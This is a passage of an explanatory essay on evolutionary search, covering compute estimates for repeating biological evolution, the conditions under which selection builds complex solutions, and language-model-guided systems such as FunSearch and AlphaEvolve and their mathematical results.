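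*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unpolished draft by Ahuja and Schmidt of work from 2023, collects other critics' estimates of the computation involved. One critic estimated that simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10⁶⁰ operations. Ege Erdil calculated that the solar energy reaching Earth could have powered 10⁴⁵ operations if each used the least energy that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced this ideal efficiency with that of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰. Erdil also argued that selection effects could multiply Cotra's figure by up to a million, since evolution might usually need far more trials than it took on Earth.

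In September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If the largest training run grew fivefold every year, closing the gap would take

$$\frac{\log\,(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log 5} \approx 20.5\ \text{years,}$$

which would be early 2046. The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Estimate | Operations | Years at fivefold growth |
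|---|---|---|
| All neurons, low end as published (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ | 17 |
| Solar energy, used as efficiently as by a human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 19 |
| All brains, with the nematode as average animal (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Solar energy, used as efficiently as physics allows (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| All neurons, high end (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

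None of these numbers is a forecast. The last row suggests that fivefold growth can't continue for long enough, because it would put a simulation of every molecule on the planet only 48 years away. According to Shulman and Bostrom, ordinary computers had recently been improving tenfold every 6.7 years. If costs fell at that rate, a given computation would become about 1,100 times cheaper over 20.5 years. Spending would have to rise nearly 200 billion-fold to supply the rest of the growth. Even if the largest run of 2025 had cost only $100 million, the run 20.5 years later would cost more than 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

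However, engineers may need far less computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding nature's inefficiencies could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether that means 5, 10 or 25. Cotra gave the evolutionary estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast, which also included estimates requiring less computation, based on how brains and neural networks learn. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, describes that date as no longer plausible and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

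The estimates show that repeating evolution is far out of reach. An artificial search has to be vastly more efficient than natural evolution, and whether it can be depends on how the two differ.

### How artificial search differs from natural selection

Turing's experimenter looks for the cause of a weakness before changing the machine. Natural mutations don't arise to fix a particular weakness, as Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few usually survive and pass on their resistance. Contact with the virus might have made them resistant, or they might already have mutated by chance. To find out which, Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, spread each on a plate covered with the virus and counted the surviving colonies.

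If the virus caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of acquiring it. The number of survivors per culture would then have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to its mean. If the mutations happened before the virus was added, the number would depend on when they happened, since a mutation ten divisions before the end leaves 1,024 resistant descendants and one near the end leaves only a few. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors, six had between one and six, and the other three had 35, 64 and 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance around 700, far too large for the virus to have caused the resistance.

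Mutations are undirected in the sense that needing resistance didn't make the bacteria more likely to acquire it, though some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. This makes evolution very inefficient. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. An artificial search can keep a record of its failures and let a person or a language model suggest repairs. That makes the search easier if the suggestions address the causes of failure. Researchers still have to test whether they do in present systems.

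Finding the cause of a failure takes more information than a score provides. Turing noticed that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted the teacher to have a separate channel for giving instructions in a language. Error messages from computer programs provide a similar channel, and they often identify the line that failed. When an animal dies young, by contrast, nothing records what went wrong in its relatives' genes.

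Natural selection also has no fixed goal. It favours intelligence only where intelligence helps an animal leave offspring, which it often doesn't. An animal that will probably be eaten within weeks gains little from being able to learn. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to reasoning, such as defences against parasites. An artificial search can select only for reasoning, which could make it far more efficient. But a search with a fixed goal can also discard traits that would later help to reach it. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display before any animal flew with them, and a search that scored only flight would have eliminated them. A fixed goal therefore helps most when every step towards it improves the score. Selecting for a goal also doesn't guarantee that whatever evolves will pursue that goal.

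In nature, the tests change because competitors evolve too. Faster foxes favour faster hares, which favour still faster foxes. This keeps supplying evolution with new tests, although some of these races leave both sides no better off. Most artificial searches use a fixed set of tasks, which makes open-ended improvement harder because selection supplies no more information once every candidate solves them all. Designers can let candidates compete against each other, as in programs that learn Go by playing themselves, or they can write a series of gradually harder tests. Nature can't plan such a series, so designers have an advantage here, but only if they can judge which tests are harder.

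Evolution also took place in the physical world, which nobody had to simulate. Robots could evolve there too, but Shulman and Bostrom calculate that repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years, because the robots would have to live in real time. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that abstract tests designed to reward reasoning would work better than any imitation of nature. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can run the test in seconds, but less clear for dealing with other people or carrying out plans over years.

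Another difference is development, the process by which genes give rise to a body and its behaviour. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the hundred trillion or so connections in a brain. Genes instead influence how the brain grows and learns. This helps evolution because growing parts adjust to one another. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit. In an ordinary program, changing one line doesn't make the other lines adapt, which is one reason random changes so often break code. The lack of development makes artificial search harder in this respect, but testing is much quicker because a program doesn't have to grow before it can be tested.

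Learning complicates the comparison further. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, compares the speeds of learning and evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that an update in a brain achieves as much as a generation of selection. But culture does advance much faster than biological evolution. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, yet they had no writing or algebra. Pope concludes that evolution is a "very bad reference class" for predicting what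 AI training will produce.

In Turing's terms, evolution produced the child's mind and culture provided most of its education. A language model has already learned much of what people have written down, so a search that starts from one doesn't have to repeat either process. This gives the search a large head start over evolution, but it also makes evolution's success much weaker evidence about how far such a search can go.

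## When does repeated selection build something complex?

Variation and selection don't guarantee progress. Bacteria have mutated and competed for more than three billion years, and nearly all are still single cells. Researchers have worked out many of the conditions for building something complex, meaning something with many parts that work only in combination. Most of this work used problems much simpler than reasoning, where researchers can change one condition at a time.

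### Partial credit

Suppose each candidate is a string of 100 binary digits and the goal is to match a hidden target. Under one scoring rule, a candidate earns a point for every correct digit. The simplest evolutionary algorithm for this problem, the (1+1) EA, keeps a single candidate. In each round it copies the candidate, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1 in 100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

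*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof that this works quickly. If one digit is wrong, the chance that a copy corrects it and changes nothing else is about 1 in 270. If 50 digits are wrong, there are 50 ways to improve, so the next improvement takes only about five copies. Most of the time therefore goes on the last few digits. According to *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the expected number of tests for a string of $n$ digits is approximately

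$$e\,n\ln n - 1.89\,n + \frac{e}{2}\ln n + 0.60$$

which comes to about 1,070 for 100 digits.

Now suppose that only the complete target earns a point. Every other string scores zero, so selection can't favor one wrong string over another, and the search can only guess. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 20 trillion years on average to find the target. Only the scores of the intermediate candidates have changed from the previous case.

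Between these extremes, a point might require a whole block of ten correct digits. If the search guesses one block at a time, each block takes 1,024 guesses on average, so all ten take about 10,000. Five blocks of twenty digits would take about five million, but a target of 1,000 digits in blocks of ten would take only about 100,000. The number of guesses depends much more on the size of the largest unrewarded step than on the length of the whole path.

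In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the effect of partial credit on computer programs. They used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs that evolved to perform certain logic functions ran faster and so left more copies. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. It requires at least five uses of the only logic instruction available, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

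Performing the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, performing harder ones increased it more, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. With these rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tested more programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

The simpler functions served as stepping stones, intermediate candidates from which a search can reach a better one. Lenski and colleagues tested whether any of them was essential by removing the reward for one or two of the eight at a time, in all 36 possible ways. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%, compared with 46% when all functions were rewarded), and at least once under each of the 36 schemes. So the designer of a search doesn't have to predict the exact route, as long as enough possible routes offer rewards along the way.

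Lenski and colleagues chose a function that simpler, rewarded functions could lead to. Someone could object that this biased the experiment toward success, but the researchers reply that the theory of evolution requires such a path. That is a fair reply in biology, but an engineer still has to find easier problems whose solutions share parts with the solution to the hard one. For EQU, the researchers could rank the functions by counting logic instructions, but nobody has a comparable ranking for most kinds of reasoning.

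### An early failure

One of the first attempts to make a computer write its own programs gave no credit for partial solutions. Richard Friedberg simulated a simple computer called Herman. Another program wrote 64-instruction programs for Herman and tested them on tasks such as computing the AND of two binary digits, which is 1 only if both digits are 1. For each of the 64 positions, it recorded which instructions had been there during successful runs and used those more often. This procedure did not evolve a population, but it had the same kind of information to work from as a search that scores only complete solutions.

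The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it failed several hundred thousand times before its first success. Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), pointed out that it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance, and he gave two reasons. The first is that an instruction is useful only together with others, so a success gives little indication of which instructions deserve the credit. The second, which he called the "mesa phenomenon", is that a small change to a program usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the search crosses wide plateaus of equal scores. A search that changes one instruction at a time can spend a long time on a plateau, testing programs that all fail in much the same way, while drawing a completely new program each time at least tries a wider range of programs.

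Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, modified the system until it was only a little worse than chance. They concluded that scoring individual instructions could help, because machines that did so outperformed machines that didn't. Minsky disagreed because he thought the modifications had merely made the changes larger and more random, which would bring the results closer to chance whether or not the machine learned anything. He wanted the system to do better than chance before he credited the learning mechanism, which is a sensible minimum for any search.

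Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. But Minsky noted that this version didn't use the learning mechanism. Friedberg had been modest about the original experiment. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he compared his progress to that of someone who wants to discover radio and has just noticed that paper sticks to a comb.

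Minsky concluded that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems, so that it can solve each new problem by combining, in fairly simple ways, the methods that solved earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were giving the machine advanced resources at the start or exploring on the scale of biological evolution.

### Inheritance

Choosing good parents achieves nothing if their offspring don't resemble them. Plant and animal breeders express this in the breeder's equation:

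$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit. Suppose a population averages 50 points and the chosen parents average 60. The offspring will average 58 if the heritability is 0.8, but only 51 if it is 0.1.

A cow may give more milk than others because of her genes or because she had better food, and only the first advantage passes to her calves. In a computer search, luck in a test acts like the better food. Suppose the quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of 4 points and the random error in a single test has a standard deviation of 8. The variance is 16 for quality and 80 for test scores, so the heritability is 16/80, or 0.2, even if the computer copies every candidate perfectly. Averaging four tests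 reduces the variance of the error from 64 to 16 and raises the heritability to 0.5.

Repeated testing leaves fewer tests for other candidates, but it can be worthwhile because a search that tests each candidate only once may often select lucky ones. With a budget of 1,000 tests and scores that follow a bell curve, testing 1,000 candidates once each and choosing the best gains about 5.8 points of true quality, while testing 250 candidates four times each gains about 8.

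If a trait is heritable enough, selection can move it far beyond its original range in the population. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize from the ears whose kernels contained the most oil. Over about a hundred generations, oil content rose from about 5% to about 20%, far above that of any ear in the original crop.

### Mutation rate

The breeder's equation leaves out the damage that new mutations do. In 1971, the German chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much of it selection can repair. Suppose a sequence has $L$ symbols and copying gets each one wrong with probability $u$. The chance of a perfect copy is then about $e^{-uL}$. If the best sequence produces $A$ times as many copies as its competitors, it survives only if $A e^{-uL}$ is greater than 1, which means that

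$$L < \frac{\ln A}{u}$$

The error threshold is the length beyond which errors destroy the best sequence faster than selection can multiply it. With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 1% per symbol, a sequence can have at most about 230 symbols. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit to about 2,300. Raising the advantage to a thousandfold while keeping the error rate at 1% raises the limit only to about 690.

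Only positions where an error does harm count towards the length limit. In Avida, copying errors replaced about one instruction in 400, which gives a limit of 277 instructions for a program with a twofold advantage. Among the programs that were first in their populations to perform EQU, the longest had 356 instructions, but none needed more than about 43 for that function. The other instructions could mutate without doing much damage.

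An experiment on poliovirus shows how sensitive copying can be to the error rate. In 2001, Shane Crotty and colleagues reported that a dose of the drug ribavirin that raised the mutation rate about tenfold made the virus's genetic material more than 99% less infectious. Biologists disagree about whether such a collapse reflects Eigen's threshold or just many lethal mutations.

A computer can protect its best candidate by keeping an exact copy, as the (1+1) EA does. Excessive mutation then wastes tests without undoing earlier progress. The waste can still be enormous. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* analyses a version of the algorithm that never spends a test on an unchanged copy. If it flips each of $n$ digits with probability $c/n$, it needs at least about

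$$\frac{e^c-1}{c}\,n\ln n$$

tests to match a long target. By this formula, setting $c$ to 10 costs nearly 1,300 times as much as setting it to 1. *Fitness Probability Distribution of Bit-Flip Mutation* (2013) reports a more general result by Carsten Witt. The expected time grows only as a power of the string's length, and not exponentially, provided that the average number of flips per copy grows no faster than the logarithm of the length.

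Larger mutations are sometimes better. On the plateaus Minsky described, no single change to a program has any effect, so the search has to make several at once. The best mutation rate therefore depends on how candidates are written.

### Small changes with small effects

Minsky observed that being able to tell which of two candidates is better makes a search faster than trying every possibility only if the comparison also helps decide where to look next. For that to happen, good candidates have to be near other good candidates, and which candidates are near each other depends on the representation, the way they are written down.

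In ordinary binary notation, for example, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. A mutation would have to flip all eight digits to get from one to the other. In another notation, Gray code, each number differs from the next in only one digit. If the best answer is 128, a search that has reached 127 can get stuck in binary but needs only one flip in Gray code.

In 1930, the British statistician Ronald Fisher showed why large random changes rarely help. If a candidate has 100 traits, a change in a random direction has about a 46% chance of bringing it closer to the ideal combination when the size of the change is 2% of the candidate's distance from that ideal. The chance falls to 16% when the size is 20% of the distance, and to about 1 in 740 when it is 60%. Very small changes help almost half the time but achieve little, so a search benefits from a range of sizes.

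Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, compared what biologists and computer scientists had learned about this problem. They defined evolvability as the ability of random variation to produce an improvement at least occasionally. Pavlicev and Wagner (2012) asked how a random genetic change can improve some traits without damaging others that already work. One answer is modularity, which Wagner and Altenberg defined as an arrangement in which most of a gene's effects fall on traits that serve the same function.

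The benefit of modularity grows with the number of parts. Suppose a mutation repairs one function in a program with nine others. If the mutation has an independent 30% chance of breaking each of the others, the chance that all nine survive is only 4%. If modularity cuts that risk to 2% per function, the chance rises to 83%.

Avida's programs were not very modular. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function, and 20 would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned nothing. The large reward for EQU made up for the damage. But Avida's designers had made programs more robust in another way. In ordinary machine code, an instruction may jump to a fixed position, such as line 40, and inserting a line before that position makes the jump go to the wrong place. Avida's jumps search for a matching pattern of instructions instead, so they can still work after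 such an insertion.

Program evolution attracted wide interest only after researchers found better representations than Friedberg's machine code. One represented a program as a tree of nested functions, so that a mutation could replace one complete expression with another. Most such mutations still make the program worse, but many more of the resulting programs run than with machine code.

Modularity can also evolve. In 1996, Wagner and Altenberg thought too little was known to judge the existing explanations of its origin. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and got non-modular designs when the goal stayed the same. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between two tasks built from the same subproblems, they got modular circuits, which adapted within a few generations of each switch. This suggests that varied but related tasks may produce reasoning procedures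 that are easier to improve, although the circuits were tiny.

### Keeping candidates that don't score best

Partial credit can also lead a search into a dead end, because a necessary step may lower the score. Lenski and colleagues traced the complete ancestry of one program that performed EQU. Of the 111 steps that led to it, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The last step before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs in the population carried that mutation. When the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, the program lost that function. They found a harmful but necessary mutation immediately before EQU in three of the 23 successful populations.

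Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied the problem with simulated robots that had to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The evolutionary algorithm could change the network's weights and add connections. In the ordinary version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well, while a robot partway along the correct path could score badly.

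In another version, Lehman and Stanley ignored the goal during selection and rewarded novelty. A robot's score depended on how far its final position was from the nearest final positions of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. If $x$ is the robot's final position and $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the $k$ nearest of the others, its novelty is their average distance:

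$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{distance}(x, y_i)$$

The experiments also included a control that gave every robot a random score. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

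Rewarding novelty took about 18,000 tests on average to solve the medium maze, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than assigning scores at random.

Novelty worked on the closed mazes because robots could finish in only so many places. Once robots had stopped in all the easy places, a new one could be novel only by getting past more walls, and eventually some robot reached the goal. The search still found the goal consistently when Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour with 200 points along its path instead of just two coordinates. But removing two outer walls gave the robots a large empty area where they could finish somewhere new without learning anything about the maze, and the advantage nearly disappeared.

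Reasoning resembles the open maze because there are many new ways to reason badly, so novelty alone is unlikely to produce a good reasoner. A common compromise is to sort candidates by how they behave and keep the best of each kind, which preserves variety but still requires some competence. Some recent self-modifying agents also keep archives of earlier versions so that their searches can return to them.

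### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that if one search method does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and gives equal weight to every way of assigning scores to candidates. It counts only tests of candidates that the method hasn't tried before. Under these conditions, all methods get the same results on average from the same number of tests.

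A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. One method always tests A and then B. A more elaborate one tests A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Both find a candidate that scores 1 within two tests in six of the eight assignments. When all assignments are equally likely, A's score carries no information about B or C, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can help.

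People often choose between learning methods by comparing them on a held-out test. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, reports that without some assumption about which problems are likely, choosing the method that does worst on this test works as well as choosing the one that does best.

The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that reasons better than its designers, or even one that does so on every problem people care about. Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are random tables of scores with no pattern. For strings of 100 binary digits, describing one such problem would take a list of about 10³⁰ scores. People couldn't learn anything about those problems either. The problems people try to solve have regularities, and a search method that exploits them can do much better than guessing.

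The theorem does mean that nobody can show an evolutionary search will work without assuming something about the problem. Success on one set of tasks is evidence about another only if the two have something relevant in common.

### What selection can learn in a feasible time

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted a theory of which mechanisms can evolve with realistic populations and in a realistic time. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) models an organism as a rule that determines how to respond to each combination of conditions. An ideal rule gives the best response every time, and an organism's fitness is how often its rule agrees with the ideal one. Each generation has a limited number of mutants, whose fitness is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a clear improvement if there is one and a neutral mutant otherwise.

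A class of rules is evolvable if this process can get as close as desired to any ideal rule in the class, and the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of conditions.

When all combinations of conditions are equally common, rules that require several conditions to be present at once are evolvable, but parity rules, which depend on whether an odd or even number of certain conditions are present, are not. For an example with three conditions, the table gives the percentage of cases in which partial versions of each rule agree with the ideal one.

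| Conditions that the rule uses | Ideal rule: respond if all three are present | Ideal rule: respond if an odd number are present |
|---|---|---|
| None (always respond) | 12.5% | 50% |
| The first | 62.5% | 50% |
| The first two | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, each correct condition raises the score. In the last column, a parity rule that uses two of the three correct conditions scores no better than one that uses none. With 50 possible conditions there are about 10¹⁵ parity rules, and their scores don't show which are nearly right. The target is therefore all-or-nothing again, even though the evaluator gives every wrong rule half the full score.

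Parity is nevertheless easy to learn from individual examples with correct answers. Each example gives a simple equation, and with 50 conditions, a little over 50 random examples are usually enough to solve for the rule. An average score doesn't contain this information. Turing's separate channel for instructions would help, since the learner could use it to find out which answers were wrong.

More detailed scores can also allow more kinds of rules to evolve. Computer scientists later studied rules that add up weighted conditions and respond if the total passes a threshold. They proved that such rules can evolve no matter how often each combination of conditions occurs, as long as no case falls too close to the threshold and the score measures the size of each error instead of just counting mistakes.

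Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the model on six classes of rules, including parity, and noted that it had been largely untested in experiments. The model's limits also apply only to evolving a particular rule directly. A search could instead evolve a procedure that learns rules from individual examples, as animals do during their lives. No parity rule is easy to evolve, but a program that solves the equations would handle all of them. This is a good reason to evolve reasoning procedures instead of answers, although the search still needs rewarded steps that lead to such a procedure.

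### Conditions for judging an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search is more likely to build something complex when it meets these conditions:

1. Partial progress raises the score. If nearly all candidates score the same until one solves the whole task, the search is little better than guessing.
2. Offspring inherit what made their parents good. Parents and offspring should both keep most of their advantage when people test them again on new tasks.
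3. Mutations leave enough of each candidate intact. If almost none of the offspring work, the changes are probably too large.
4. The representation allows a mutation to repair one part without breaking several others.
5. The population or archive includes some candidates that don't score best, and they differ in ways that matter for the task.
6. The search space contains better candidates, and the search finds them in fewer tests than random guessing or a simpler method would.
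7. The tasks continue to separate better candidates from worse ones as the population improves.
8. The score measures what people want, since otherwise a more effective search may only get better at exploiting the test.

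## What happens when a language model proposes the mutations?

Random mutations rarely improve ordinary program code, especially when an improvement takes several changes at once. There are about 19,000 ways to replace one character in a 200-character function and about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to replace five, nearly all of which produce code that won't run. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), most researchers who evolve programs therefore mutate larger pieces of code, such as whole if/else statements. But someone has to choose suitable pieces for each new problem, and that choice limits what can evolve.

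In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the mutations. They used a model trained on records of changes to public code. Each record contains a file, the change a programmer made to it and a short message explaining the change. Given a new file and a message such as "Changed parameters", the model predicts a change that a programmer might make.

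*Evolution through Large Models* compared a language model's mutations with random ones by measuring how often a single mutation could repair a buggy program. The test used a function that computes whether an odd number of four binary digits are 1, with up to five bugs added. The first four were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong divisor. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and 100,000 attempts never fixed all five. The language model, which had only 300 million weights, did fix all five. Its success rate fell mainly at the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake from the others.

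If a program has five misnamed variables, random mutation has to find each correction separately. If each correction has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of making all five at once is 1 in ten billion. A language model that corrects one name will probably correct the others too, because programmers usually do. The evaluator supplies no more information than it does with random mutation, so the extra information comes from the human code the model was trained on.

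Parity functions are common in public code, so they are an easy test for a language model. Lehman and colleagues also tried a task that was new to the model, writing Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator. The search started from one mediocre human-designed robot and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch as the first system to use a language model to make discoveries on open mathematical problems. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$. With four digits, this is the same as finding the most cards from the game Set that can lie on a table without containing a valid set. The answer is 20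 of the 81 cards, but mathematicians know the exact answer only for up to six digits.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues explain that FunSearch evolved only the critical part of the program, the function that assigns a priority to each list. At first, this function returned zero for every list. The researchers wrote the rest of the program as a fixed skeleton that sorts all the lists by priority and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would break the rule. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the opening line of version 2. The model then completed version 2 as it would continue any other text with a pattern.

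With about a million samples from the model, the search found a cap set of 512 lists with eight digits, where the previous record was 496. Another evolved function raised the lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with the number of digits from 2.2180 to 2.2184. By reading that function, the researchers noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to raise the limit further. The best upper limit is 2.756, so most of the question remains open. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than any known one can't have come straight from the model's training data. That argument is convincing for the result itself, but the programming techniques behind it probably did come from the training data.

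### Islands and MAP-Elites

A search that builds only on its best programs soon contains little except variations on one idea. FunSearch therefore divides its population into islands, groups of programs that evolve separately. It periodically clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This spreads good ideas, while the time between restarts lets islands develop different ones.

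MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A 20-line program that scores 60 stays in the population even if a 300-line program scores 90, because only a better program of similar length can replace it. AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island-based models, which evolve several populations separately.

### How AlphaEvolve works

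Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system's loop as follows.

1. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The marked parts can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
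3. It puts these programs into a prompt together with their scores, instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or a research paper. A language model can write some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database.
4. A language model proposes changes in the form of diffs. Each diff quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives a replacement for it. The rest of the program stays as it was, so the child inherits most of what made its parent good.
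5. The evaluator tests the child in stages. Quick, easy tests come first, and only a child that does well on them goes on to the harder ones. This weeds out poor candidates early. Because AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates, it can afford to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, where it can become a parent.

The original version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a slower one that occasionally produced better ones. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with better language models, whereas FunSearch had not benefited from larger ones.

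They tested how much the parts contribute by removing them one at a time on a set of matrix problems. Results got worse when they:

- fed the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier candidates;
- left the background information out of the prompt;
- stopped the instructions from evolving;
- let only one function change instead of the whole file;
- used only a small language model.

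Removing the first two also worsened results on a second problem, sphere packing. The tests cover only two problems, with three runs per setting. A version that never builds on the solutions it finds is also a weak baseline to compare evolution against.

### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are tables of numbers with four rows and four columns. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

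Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it applies at five levels, and the number of multiplications falls to

$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 90\%$$

of what Strassen's method needs.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard program that uses gradient descent. The evaluator measured the smallest number of multiplications each program achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. A sequence of 15 mutations changed how the program started and how it adjusted its numbers, and added random noise and a reward for numbers close to whole or half numbers. The reward helped because the evaluator rounded the numbers to make sure the method was exact.

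Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" after 56 years. The qualifier is needed because Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also uses only 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. But his method relies on $ab$ being equal to $ba$, which isn't generally true when $a$ and $b$ are matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such methods exist. An earlier Google DeepMind system had also found a method that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

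Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, later used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to turn AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller rounding errors. The 48-multiplication method is an advance, but Dumas and colleagues mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, which makes its claim to have been first less secure than the headlines suggested.

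AlphaEvolve lowered the record number of multiplications needed for 14 matrix sizes. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether fewer would be enough.

### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. By their count, it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible. The improvements were mostly small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. For 26 circles in a unit square, it raised the sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.6358.

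In the later study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues found the method most effective when a smooth score let the search improve step by step. On some problems without such a score, it failed to reach results that people had already found.

Their most interesting success concerns Kakeya sets, collections of points that contain a line in every direction. The problem is to make these sets as small as possible in a finite grid where lines wrap around at the edges. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that constructs small Kakeya sets for a family of grids. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for the size of the sets. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. A result on the related Nikodym problem inspired a paper by Terence Tao, one of the study's four authors.

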